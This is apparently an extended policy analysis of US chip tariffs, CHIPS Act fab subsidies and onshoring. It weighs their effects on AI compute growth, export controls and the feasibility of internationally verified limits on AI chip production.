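But CSIS conclude that a tariff that exempts companies building in America would probably add very little to the cost of data centres, because Nvidia, TSMC and the largest buyers of AI chips have all committed to American manufacturing. This is close to the policy Lutnick described. Advocates who hope the coming tariff will slow AI are therefore likely to be disappointed, unless the exemption is much less generous than he suggested.

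Chip tariffs might even speed AI up later. Companies earn tariff relief by building fabs, and if those fabs add to what they would have built elsewhere, the world ends up with more chips. Higher American production costs could somewhat offset this effect, and Korea JoongAng Daily notes that memory makers might pass those costs on to companies building servers and data centres. A tariff on chipmaking machines would raise the cost of American fabs further. Rhodium Group's *Trump Has A Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It*, published before the January proclamation, warned that the planned tariffs would cover machines from ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron.

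### Data centres abroad, strained alliances and richer firms

Even a tariff that raised the price of compute might not make AI safer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, higher prices reduce the risk of disaster only if safety gets hard enough to achieve as AI becomes more powerful. Their model also has one price for everyone, whereas a tariff would apply only to chips entering the United States.

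A company can avoid the American chip tariff by building its data centre in another country, and still serve American customers. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that data centres go wherever chips and power together are cheapest, because distance to the user matters for little besides high-speed financial trading. If so, a modest tariff could move a lot of computing power abroad. The move would take time, because power connections and building permits limit where companies can build.

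This makes the industry's estimates hard to use for safety purposes. Stan describes an earlier CCIA estimate that removing the exemption would lead companies to cancel, delay or relocate about $450 billion of planned capacity. An American trade group would count all of that as a loss, but for someone who wants to slow AI, a cancelled data centre is a gain, a delayed one is a smaller gain, and one that opens in Malaysia instead of Virginia is no gain. The relocation may even be a loss, since American inspectors can't visit the data centre without Malaysia's cooperation.

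The US government would keep some control over data centres that moved abroad. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes a November 2026 export rule that requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries where officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also limits how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to companies from China and other countries of concern. An American company could therefore still escape the tariff by building in Malaysia, but the US government would know about the chips.

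A broad tariff could also reduce some of the goodwill that US export controls depend on. Washington needs the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines from China, and it needs Taiwan and South Korea to help control chips and memory. The strain is most visible in South Korea, where American officials want Korean chipmakers to invest more in the United States, on top of a $200 billion investment package that the two governments are already discussing. Korean critics see a threat to the country's "industrial sovereignty", since Washington increased the pressure at about the time Seoul began work on its own new chip cluster.

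President Lee Jae Myung responded to Greer's findings in late November by defending state support for the chip industry. In The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026), he describes industrial competition as a contest between nations in which governments now have a bigger role than individual companies. Seoul still said it would keep negotiating. This is evidence of friction over trade, and South Korea could resent the tariffs while continuing to cooperate on China. But a safety advocate who hopes countries like South Korea will one day enforce common rules on AI has little to gain from angering them over memory chips. CSIS recommends coordinating exemptions with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union, which would reduce the friction but also remove most of the tariff's effect on prices.

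CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* argues that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have enough cash to absorb higher prices for a while, but that smaller labs and startups could not compete if server costs rose by 50% to 75%. The data-centre exemption already gives large companies some of this advantage. According to CCIA, it covers only sites above 100 megawatts, which few companies can afford to build, although separate exemptions for research and startups help some smaller users.

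Whether having fewer AI developers is bad for safety depends on which risks worry someone most. A government can supervise five large developers more easily than fifty small ones, and less competition may mean less pressure to cut corners. But a tariff could price out universities and small safety groups that study AI systems, while barely slowing the companies that build the most powerful ones. It would also give a few companies more power, which worries many safety-minded researchers.

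### What people have said

Most published opposition to chip tariffs is economic and comes from outside AI safety. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-innovation think tank, wants the administration to drop chip tariffs altogether. Its *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* estimates that a blanket 25% tariff would cost the American economy more than $58 billion in the first year and $1.6 trillion over ten years. If the tariffs stay, ITIF wants companies that build data centres to qualify for relief along with those that build fabs. CSIS would exempt chips for American data centres for five years and then introduce tariffs as domestic production grows.

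CCIA, CSIS and ITIF all treat fewer or more expensive data centres as a harm to the United States. So does *The Impact of U.S. Tariffs on AI*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, which argues that tariffs will slow AI progress by making hardware harder to get. Someone who thinks AI is moving dangerously fast could accept all of their estimates and count some of these harms as benefits.

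Safety-minded researchers have published very little about chip tariffs. The Commerce Department asked for public comments on its chip investigation in April 2025, but it is unclear whether any AI safety organisation sent one. The institutes that have written most about chips and safety have focused on export controls and security features. The published material that bears on tariffs is mostly blog posts and forum comments about American compute in general, so researchers' views on a tariff largely have to be inferred.

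Some AI safety writing gives reasons to oppose chip tariffs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that a basic American strategy would preserve the country's compute advantage for as long as possible. A broad tariff on data-centre hardware would work against that by raising the price of compute in the United States but not in China. People who want a negotiated pause can also oppose tariffs. Some who work on export controls argue that China will agree to stop only if it expects to lose the race otherwise, and a tariff that weakened America's lead would reduce American leverage before talks began.

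Others object to arguing about AI policy in terms of who wins the race. In May 2025, eight months before the chip tariff, the blogger Zvi (2025) complained in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* that the US government was set on losing the AI race in the name of winning it. He thought a government that put winning first should at least try to win. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this a bizarre pair of claims and an example of a common mistake in the AI safety community. His objection would also apply to a safety advocate who opposed a tariff mainly because America might lose its lead.

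In the same discussion, one commenter gave the clearest welcome to an American slowdown, writing that it was good when the US government damaged its own AI efforts and that safety advocates shouldn't risk interrupting. The commenter then distinguished between such mistakes by whether they slow the United States and whether they speed up anyone else. By that test, a tariff that leads companies to cancel data centres looks much better than one that leads companies to move them abroad. But a single forum comment is not enough evidence to attribute this view to any organised part of AI safety.

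The AI researcher David Krueger wants to go much further and take apart the supply chain for AI compute (*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, 2026). A tariff that rewards companies for building new fabs would enlarge that supply chain, although higher chip prices might look like a small step towards his goal. Someone with his aims would want a tariff with no exemption for data centres and no relief for new fabs, preferably in every country with a large AI industry. The Trump administration's plan for companies that build in America is nearly the opposite.

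## How much AI computing power the subsidies add, and when

Whether chip subsidies speed up AI depends largely on whether they lead to AI chips that nobody would otherwise have made. Economists call the new production that a subsidy causes its additionality. The evidence suggests that the subsidies did a lot to bring fabs to the United States but probably much less to increase the number of AI chips in the world.

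### Whether companies would have built in America anyway

Mike Schmidt, who directed the Commerce Department office behind the manufacturing grants, thinks the United States would have got some new fabs without the CHIPS Act, but far fewer. In *Mike Schmidt Talks CHIPS and U.S. Industrial Policy* (Harrell, Schmidt and Patja, 2026), he says that all five leading-edge chipmakers (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron and SK Hynix) now have projects in the United States, while no other economy has more than two. His office studied each project's finances and tried to offer just enough, on top of the tax credit, to make America as attractive as Taiwan or South Korea. If its estimates were right, those fabs are in the United States because of the subsidy. But Schmidt is judging his own programme, and the companies knew their costs better than he did and had an incentive to ask for more than they needed.

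American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, reports that TSMC raised its planned US investment from $12 billion to $40 billion after the CHIPS Act passed, and to $65 billion in 2024, when it secured $6.6 billion in grants. TSMC added another $100 billion in March 2025 without a bigger grant, which AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Needs Reassurances on Semiconductor Reshoring* attributes partly to Trump's pressure and tariff threats. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports a further $100 billion in July 2026 for at least four more fabs and some packaging plants. The grant is now about 2.5% of the $265 billion TSMC has promised.

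That doesn't prove TSMC would build without subsidies, because the tax credit grows with the investment. If all of the latest $100 billion qualified at 35%, the credit would be worth $35 billion, more than five times the grant.

Customer demand seems to affect when a fab opens more than subsidies do. TSMC and Intel both had large CHIPS Act awards, but their schedules moved in opposite directions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), TSMC moved up volume production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI chips. Intel postponed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and warned that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers.

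Outside evaluations are less conclusive. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* summarises a study by the economists Bilge Erten, Joseph Stiglitz and Eric Verhoogen, who used county employment data to estimate that the law created about 15,000 direct semiconductor jobs and twice as many indirect ones. This is good evidence that the law had an effect in the United States, but American employment data can't show whether a job in Arizona replaced one in Taiwan. The Biden administration expected the United States to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) by 2030. According to the Daily Reporter (2025), researchers at the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, answered "Maybe" when they considered whether the country could reach that goal.

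Sceptics say that a grant can free up a company's own money for other uses. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* gives the example of GlobalFoundries, which received an award of up to $1.5 billion and later announced $500 million in share buybacks. The buybacks suggest that the company had cash to spare, but they are weak evidence about AI computing power because GlobalFoundries doesn't make leading-edge processors.

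### More chips, or the same chips somewhere else

A fab that America would not have had without subsidies may still add nothing to the world's chip supply. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Schmidt says that a huge worldwide expansion of chipmaking was "inevitable" once the AI boom took off, and that the CHIPS Act was about where the fabs would go. If he is right, the subsidies mostly changed where chips are made, and the acceleration argument is much weaker. His view deserves some weight because it gives his own programme less credit than he could have claimed.

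TSMC is still building in Taiwan. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) counts nearly 20 TSMC fabs and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan and five or six overseas. The American plants might add to TSMC's total, or they might replace plants it would otherwise have built in Taiwan. The supply of equipment limits how much a subsidy can add in the short run. All leading-edge fabs need lithography machines from ASML, so when those machines are scarce, sending one to Phoenix leaves one fewer for Taiwan.

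Moving a fab to America may delay its chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, partly because few American construction workers have experience with them. Waiting for subsidies also took time. TSMC cited uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab in 2024, and some trade publications gave a similar explanation for Samsung's delay in Texas.

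The best evidence for the opponents comes from Todd Fisher, the grant office's first chief investment officer, who told ChinaTalk that the programme sped up construction in America and that demand then grew much faster than forecast. Forecasters had expected chip sales to reach $1 trillion perhaps by 2030, but by early 2026 Fisher expected them to reach that level within the year. Companies that underestimated demand may have planned too few fabs. If subsidies persuaded them to start more fabs early, the world had extra capacity when the boom came. This probably happened to some extent, though we can't observe what TSMC would have built in Taiwan instead.

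A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. AmCham Taiwan cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States will have 28% of advanced logic production by 2032, up from almost nothing. If American fabs make the same mix of AI and other chips as fabs elsewhere, and a fifth of American output exists only because of subsidies, the world has about 6% more AI chips than it would have had without them. The table converts such increases into time, assuming either that compute doubles every six months, as in the tariff calculation, or that it grows more slowly.

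| Share of American output that is new to the world | Increase in world supply | Time gained if compute doubles every 6 months | Time gained if it doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| 50% | 16% | 1.3 months | 5 months |
| 100% | 39% | 2.8 months | 11 months |

The last row is almost certainly too high. Boston Consulting Group expected the law to more than triple America's share of investment in advanced logic, so the United States would have attracted some of that investment without the law. The top row seems closer to what Schmidt describes. The slower doubling time matters because adding chips may become harder as the industry grows, and the same percentage increase would then take longer to match.

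### Which of the fabs make AI chips

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion for 40 manufacturing projects. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 59% of this was for leading-edge logic, 20% for leading-edge memory and 10% for older kinds of chip. Most of the money therefore supports the kinds of factory needed for AI, though many of these factories also make chips for phones and ordinary computers.

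| Project | What it makes | Status or target date | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4nm processors | In production | Nvidia GB300 processors, among others |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3nm processors | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 | Likely, given that AI demand brought the date forward |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | Advanced processors | Equipment arrives from September 2027 | Likely |
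| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | Processors on Intel's 18A process | In production | Intel's own processors |
| Intel Arizona, Fab 62 | Not announced | Operating by the end of 2028 | Not announced |
| Intel Ohio, two fabs | Advanced processors | Construction finished in 2030 and 2031 | No major outside customer yet |
| Samsung Texas, first fab | 2nm processors | Trial runs due December 2026, volume production in 2027 | Tesla's AI chips |
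| Samsung Texas, second fab | 2nm chips | Production in 2030 | Parts for AI memory, reportedly |
| Micron New York, first fab | Memory | Opening in the third quarter of 2030 | Possible |
| SK Hynix Indiana | Packaging for high-bandwidth memory | Award made in December 2024 | Direct |

TSMC is the only company on this list known to be making processors for AI data centres in its subsidised fabs. Its Arizona site made its first Nvidia GB300 GPUs in July, but they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). By then the first fab there was already contributing to TSMC's profits, according to Chen (2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Data centres get only part of the Arizona output, because TSMC's other customers there include Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm (The Korea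 Times 2026, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion*). TSMC planned to break ground on a fifth phase there on 4 December 2026.

Reports differ on which chips the second Arizona fab will make. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) says 2nm, but this appears to be a mistake, because the same article mentions three new 3nm fabs and describes only two besides this one.

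Intel makes some of the most advanced chips in America, but UA.News' *Intel installs first large load-bearing truss at Ohio factory* reports that no major outside company has signed up for its 18A process. Intel has therefore added little so far to the supply of specialised AI chips. It is installing tools in Fab 62 but has not said what the fab will make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

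Samsung's first Texas fab will make AI chips for Tesla. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) describes AI5 as a chip for self-driving systems, which are not what most safety advocates worry about. Its successor, AI6, is due in 2027 under a $16.5 billion contract, according to the Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). The second fab may matter more. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Reuters, says that AMD and Nvidia have booked all of the fab's planned capacity for base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of a stack of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung declined to comment on the orders.

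### Why a chip's price would hardly change

Subsidies could also speed up AI by making each chip cheaper, but the cost of the fab is a small part of what a customer pays for an AI chip. *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that the capacity to make 20,000 2nm wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. The example below uses the middle of that range, $30 billion, spreads it over five years and assumes that all of it qualifies for the tax credit. It also assumes 50 working processors per wafer, two processors per AI chip (as in Nvidia's Blackwell designs) and a price of $30,000 per AI chip.

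| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the fab | $30 billion |
| Wafers made in five years | 1.2 million |
| Fab cost per wafer | $25,000 |
| Tax credit per wafer, at 35% | $8,750 |
| Tax credit per processor | $175 |
| Tax credit per AI chip | $350 |
| Share of a $30,000 price | 1.2% |

If TSMC and Nvidia passed the full subsidy on to customers, and customers spent the savings on more chips, compute would arrive about three days early. If the fab ran for ten years, the saving per chip would be half as large.

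Customers would probably get less than that. Schmidt's office set the grants to cover the extra cost of building in America, and a company that receives only that much has no saving to pass on. Congress raised the tax credit after most of the awards, so some companies may now get more than they needed, but the extra ten percentage points come to only $100 per AI chip in this example.

Chips are also scarce, so their sellers have little reason to cut prices. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer. Samsung has said that demand for its advanced processes is growing faster than it can add capacity (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*). A subsidy in such a market mostly adds to profits unless it leads to more chips.

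People who doubt that subsidies matter sometimes compare them with technology companies' spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, so the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for manufacturing equals about 20 days of that spending. The government is also paying out the subsidies over many years, with the last project milestone due in 2033.

This comparison shows only the scale of the two sums. The four companies are buying finished chips, buildings and power equipment, while the grants help pay for factories that will make chips for years. The $30 billion fab in the example could produce processors for 6 million AI chips a year, worth $180 billion at $30,000 each, if it made nothing else and its customers could get enough memory and packaging. So although a subsidy barely changes the price of a chip, a single extra fab could add a lot of compute.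 TSMC would probably want to build such a fab somewhere even without public money, because its customers would earn so much from the output.

### New money for AI hardware

The government's newer chip awards are aimed much more directly at AI. Most of the $874 million announced in July 2026 would go to memory, packaging and optical links. According to CEPA, Extropic would also get money for low-power computing and Aeluma for specialist materials.

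These awards make it harder to argue that chip subsidies hardly affect AI. If a shortage of memory or packaging limits the number of AI chips, another processor fab won't add any until the shortage ends, but a small investment in memory or packaging could make existing fabs more useful. A better optical link could also make existing processors more productive by reducing the time they spend waiting for data.

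The amounts are still small, about 2% of the manufacturing fund. Support for this kind of work has also been unsteady. GAO found that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards in its advanced packaging programme.

Some of the earlier grants had already shifted towards AI hardware. Fisher says his office used its grants to attract advanced packaging plants that companies weren't considering in the programme's first year. One recipient, Amkor, has an award of up to $407 million and plans a plant in Arizona, but the expected opening has been delayed from 2027 to 2028.

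### What the construction times mean for AI forecasts

A subsidy decided today won't produce chips for about four years. Samsung planned to start building its second Texas fab in November 2026 and begin production in 2030. TSMC's proposed Texas fab would start construction in 2027, open in 2031 and reach full operation a year later. Older projects have taken longer. Intel announced its Ohio site in 2022 and hoped to ship chips from it in 2025, but now expects the first fab there to open in 2030 or 2031.

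New American fabs also start with older technology. TSMC began making 2nm chips in volume in Taiwan in late 2025 and expects to introduce a newer generation in 2028. By 2031, when the Texas fab could start making 2nm chips, it would be at least one generation behind.

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later. Someone who expects it by the end of 2029 has little reason to fight over new fab subsidies. The American fabs that could affect AI by then are already running or under construction, including TSMC's first three in Arizona and Samsung's first in Texas, and ending the tax credit for new projects wouldn't close them. The bill to extend the credit by five years would mostly support plants that open in the 2030s. This delay also weakens the case for supporting the bill, because those plants would open too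 late to protect the chip supply in 2029. An advocate with this forecast would do better to work on who gets existing chips and what developers do with them.

The subsidies matter more to someone who expects such AI after 2040. A fab that opens in 2031 could make chips for a decade before then, and the workers and suppliers around it would make the next fab cheaper to build. Hassan Khan, who worked in Schmidt's office, told Stratechery that companies were already building their second American fabs faster because they had trained the workers and were copying the first. If compute growth slows, the same extra capacity also moves a given level of compute forward by more time, as the table of doubling times shows.

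Over 15 years, chip companies may respond to extra fabs in America by building fewer elsewhere, so a single round of subsidies in the 2020s would probably have little effect on the amount of compute in 2040. Permanent subsidies could have a large effect, especially if other governments matched them. Opponents of subsidies who expect advanced AI to be many years away should therefore worry more about a tax credit that Congress keeps renewing than about any one fab.

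## Whether the location of chip factories changes what governments can control

A fab that adds little computing power could still matter if its location gave a government more control over AI. For the United States, that depends on what it could do to a factory in Arizona that it can't already do to one in Taiwan.

### Powers over a factory at home

A government can inspect a chip factory on its own soil, require a licence for production, require certain features in the chips, cap output or order production to stop. American regulators do similar things in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites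 both as precedents for monitoring data centres.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group, wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI until someone can build it safely. Under its draft treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the processor and memory factories through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. A factory without this monitoring would have to stop making AI chips but could keep making phone chips, because inspectors can recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

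Congress would probably have to pass a law before officials could cap a chip factory's output or shut it down for AI safety reasons. Once it did, American courts could enforce the order even if another government objected, which is the main advantage of a factory in Arizona over one in Taiwan.

### American rules in Taiwanese factories

The US government already has a good deal of power over chip factories abroad, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. All the leading chip factories outside China depend on at least one of these. A Taiwanese manufacturer may therefore need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send a chip to China, even if the chip never passes through the United States. In 2020 the United States used the rule to stop TSMC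 from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

A manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk losing American machines, parts and customers. Congress has made similar threats before. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), after a Toshiba subsidiary sold high-tech equipment to the Soviet Union, the Senate voted to bar Toshiba from selling in the United States for at least two years, and its chairman and president resigned within hours.

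The American export rule of November 2026 extends Washington's control over foreign chip factories. Fabs and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless its designer had American approval or they could show otherwise. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the licence requirement for unapproved designers applies worldwide, and that designers based in Israel are among those who can't use the easier route to approval. An Israeli designer may now need Washington's permission before a Taiwanese fab can deliver its chips.

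The same rule's limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre above that limit needs a licence even for chips it has already installed.

The US government also has some influence over how Taiwanese fabs divide their capacity, because the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China protects the share that serves American customers. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the rule limits a seller's shipments of a product to China to half the number of units it ships to US customers, and chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

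These powers have gaps. Export rules control where chips go, so they can't directly cap how many TSMC makes. American inspectors need Taiwan's permission to enter a Taiwanese fab. The rules also stop working on any manufacturer that doesn't need American technology. The Netherlands and Japan help delay that by restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China, but they could lift those restrictions.

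Enforcement of export controls is also weak. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has too little money and outdated computer systems, despite bipartisan support for its work. Fabs in Arizona wouldn't help much, because smugglers usually divert chips after they leave the factory.

### Few factories or many

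Onshoring may also make the whole industry harder to supervise. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Inspectors could monitor so few plants fairly easily. If governments everywhere subsidise fabs, inspectors will have more plants to visit, companies to deal with and governments to ask for permission.

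In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes this argument on behalf of governments that may one day want to restrain AI. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks the chip industry should stay concentrated. He thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, as long as the new ones come from a few known places. At a minimum, he wants governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries that would probably accept inspections later.

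Some parts of the supply chain are still extremely concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 and advanced packaging scores 8,100.

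How concentrated chip production appears depends on whether one counts companies or countries. Suppose TSMC made all the world's leading AI processors in Taiwan, then moved 30% of production to Arizona, about the share of its most advanced chips it expects to make there. The concentration score by company would stay at 10,000, while the score by country would fall to 5,800 (70² + 30²). If a revived Intel took that 30% instead, both scores would fall to 5,800. Inspectors would have another site to visit in either case, but with Intel they would also have another company to deal with.

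The number of governments whose consent an agreement needs matters more than either. A fab in Arizona doesn't add to that number, because any serious international limit on AI would have to include the United States anyway. Fabs in Japan or Germany would each add another government, which could delay an agreement or ask for something in return. But these governments already cooperate with Washington on export controls, so spreading fabs among allies looks like a minor problem that patient diplomacy could overcome.

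The spread of chip factories beyond allies is more dangerous, because a government that refuses inspections could go on making chips for many years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Under their draft treaty, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would require agreement from the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. AI chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built its own chip industry and then left could keep making new ones.

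American subsidies don't directly cause this kind of spread, since the fabs they pay for are in the United States. The biggest threat to concentration is China's own chip industry. Ball thinks export controls have made China invest more in catching up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Yoon et al., 2026) reports mixed evidence on China's progress. One expert says China is generations behind in segments such as lithography, while another says Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. If the second view is closer to the truth, governance that depends on a few allied factories may not last long, wherever the allies build them.

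### What a halt would require from chip factories

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, MIRI, 2025) lists five measures that governments could take at the manufacturing stage and grades the technology for each. "High" means there is no technical obstacle, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that no working prototype exists. The researchers call these grades preliminary. The last two columns compare the effects of more fabs in the United States with those of new fabs in many countries.

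| Measure | Readiness | More fabs in the United States | New fabs in many countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect new fabs | High | Little effect, since permits and subsidy claims reveal them | Somewhat harder, with more legitimate projects to check |
| Control equipment and materials | Medium | Little effect while the same few suppliers remain | Harder, especially outside allied countries |
| Inspect fabs | Medium | Easier for Washington, but rivals need its consent | Harder, with more sites and more permissions |
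| Shut fabs down and prove it | High | Easier to order, no easier to prove | Harder, because each government has to agree |
| Check that chips have required control features | Low | Slightly easier to check production | Harder, with more production lines to sample |

Detecting secret chip production looks manageable in every case. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests watching suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of machines or materials. A government could also hide extra machines inside a declared fab, so inspectors would check the building's design for secret rooms and monitor what goes in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a covert chip supply chain as very difficult to build. Subsidies in many countries would give a secret project more legitimate orders to hide among, but the project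 would still need machines from ASML.

The same work rates physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible within a year, a higher rating than the "medium" in the table. Inspectors could count the chips, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that they could also notice if a factory was leaving out features that governments had agreed to require. Politics would probably be the harder part. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections for 13 years at places that had made intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a plant and x-ray some of them, but they had to stay outside the plant.

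Onshoring could ease a sovereignty problem with international inspections of chip factories. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so a treaty that sent Chinese inspectors into Taiwanese fabs would raise the question of who governs the island. Many Americans would object to Chinese inspectors in Arizona, but the American and Chinese governments could agree on inspections there between themselves, as Washington and Moscow did for missiles.

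Outsiders could verify a fab shutdown with satellite images and electricity data, which work equally well in Arizona and Taiwan. The fab's location affects only who has the power to order the shutdown. This matters most for what Barnett and colleagues call a chip production moratorium, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. They think it would be easier to check than rules about how people use chips, because rivals would only have to confirm that nobody was making new ones. If the United States wanted to start such a pause alone, it could close the fabs on its own soil, but it would need Taiwan's agreement or severe pressure on TSMC to stop the rest.

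The government's ability to require certain chip features depends even less on where the factory is. Nvidia is an American company, so Congress can regulate its designs wherever TSMC makes the chips. Inspectors would still need to test a random sample of finished chips to check that the factory had followed the design.

More American chipmaking capacity could also make an agreement harder to reach. The draft treaty allows a limit on total AI chip production, so that no country can build up spare capacity, leave the treaty and race to superintelligence. China would have reason to worry about subsidised American fabs, since they would let the United States leave the treaty without depending on Taiwan for chips.

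### How Washington has used its control

The safety case for American control depends on the US government using it for safety. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and it took eighteen months to publish a replacement. Meanwhile, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in Southeast Asian data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. The Commerce Department now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. If so, it left an important rule largely unenforced for three years.

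The administration also banned direct chip sales to China in 2025 and then reversed the ban, partly because of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Observer. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to late July 2026. The November rule then tightened control over Chinese access to chips abroad.

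These changes mostly concerned chips from Taiwanese factories. Washington could loosen or tighten the rules without having the factories in the United States, and having them there wouldn't have changed its decisions. Its aims were also mostly about competition with China. The January conditions reserve chips for American customers, and the November rule makes exceptions for American-owned companies. Both rules leave American developers free to use as much computing power as they can buy.

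At home, the administration has removed rules that applied more directly to AI development. In January 2025, it revoked the requirement to report large training runs. The November 2026 rule then abolished an export control on the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced models. This had little immediate effect, because the control was part of the Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

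Ball's paper suggests why even people who take AI risks seriously might not want chip controls at home. He thinks advanced AI needs some form of governance and proposes that private bodies certify developers. But he thinks denying computing power to the domestic economy is senseless, and he regards chips that monitor their users as a government-mandated security weakness. He would accept a narrower bargain that gives data centres faster permits in return for strict cybersecurity.

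Congress has been more cautious than the president about sales to China. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require a certification to Congress 30 days before the Commerce Department licensed exports of certain AI chips to China or other countries of concern. The bill is weak evidence that Congress would limit American companies, though, because it is a check on exports.

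Safety advocates who mainly want China to have less computing power can welcome the November rule, but this record gives little reason to hope that Washington will restrain American developers. It also doesn't show that Taiwan or South Korea would be more willing to do so.

### A later government and a stronger chip lobby

A fab can run for decades, so which country has jurisdiction over it may matter more under a future president than under this one. Someone who distrusts the current administration could still want the factories in place for a successor. Barnett makes a similar argument for acting early. Nobody knows which AI system or how many untracked chips would make restraint impossible, so he wants governments to preserve that option before they are sure they need it.

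This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't clearly support fab subsidies. Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chip use, requiring AI companies to report what their systems can do, and talking to China. He doesn't list moving fabs to the United States. His minimum standard for chipmaking equipment would allow such a move if the United States would accept inspections. Its past treaties with Moscow suggest that it might, but a later government would have to be willing to let Chinese officials inspect American factories.

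A future government that wanted restraint would also face an industry with reasons to resist it. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against limits because their leaders believe in the technology and stand to gain from it. Chipmakers have a similar financial interest, since a cap on AI chips would cut their sales. Nvidia has had great influence in Washington without owning any fabs, so this problem doesn't depend on onshoring. But domestic factories would add to the resistance by creating local jobs that politicians want to protect. The two senators behind the bill to extend the chip tax credit come from Texas and Arizona, and the federal government owns part of Intel.

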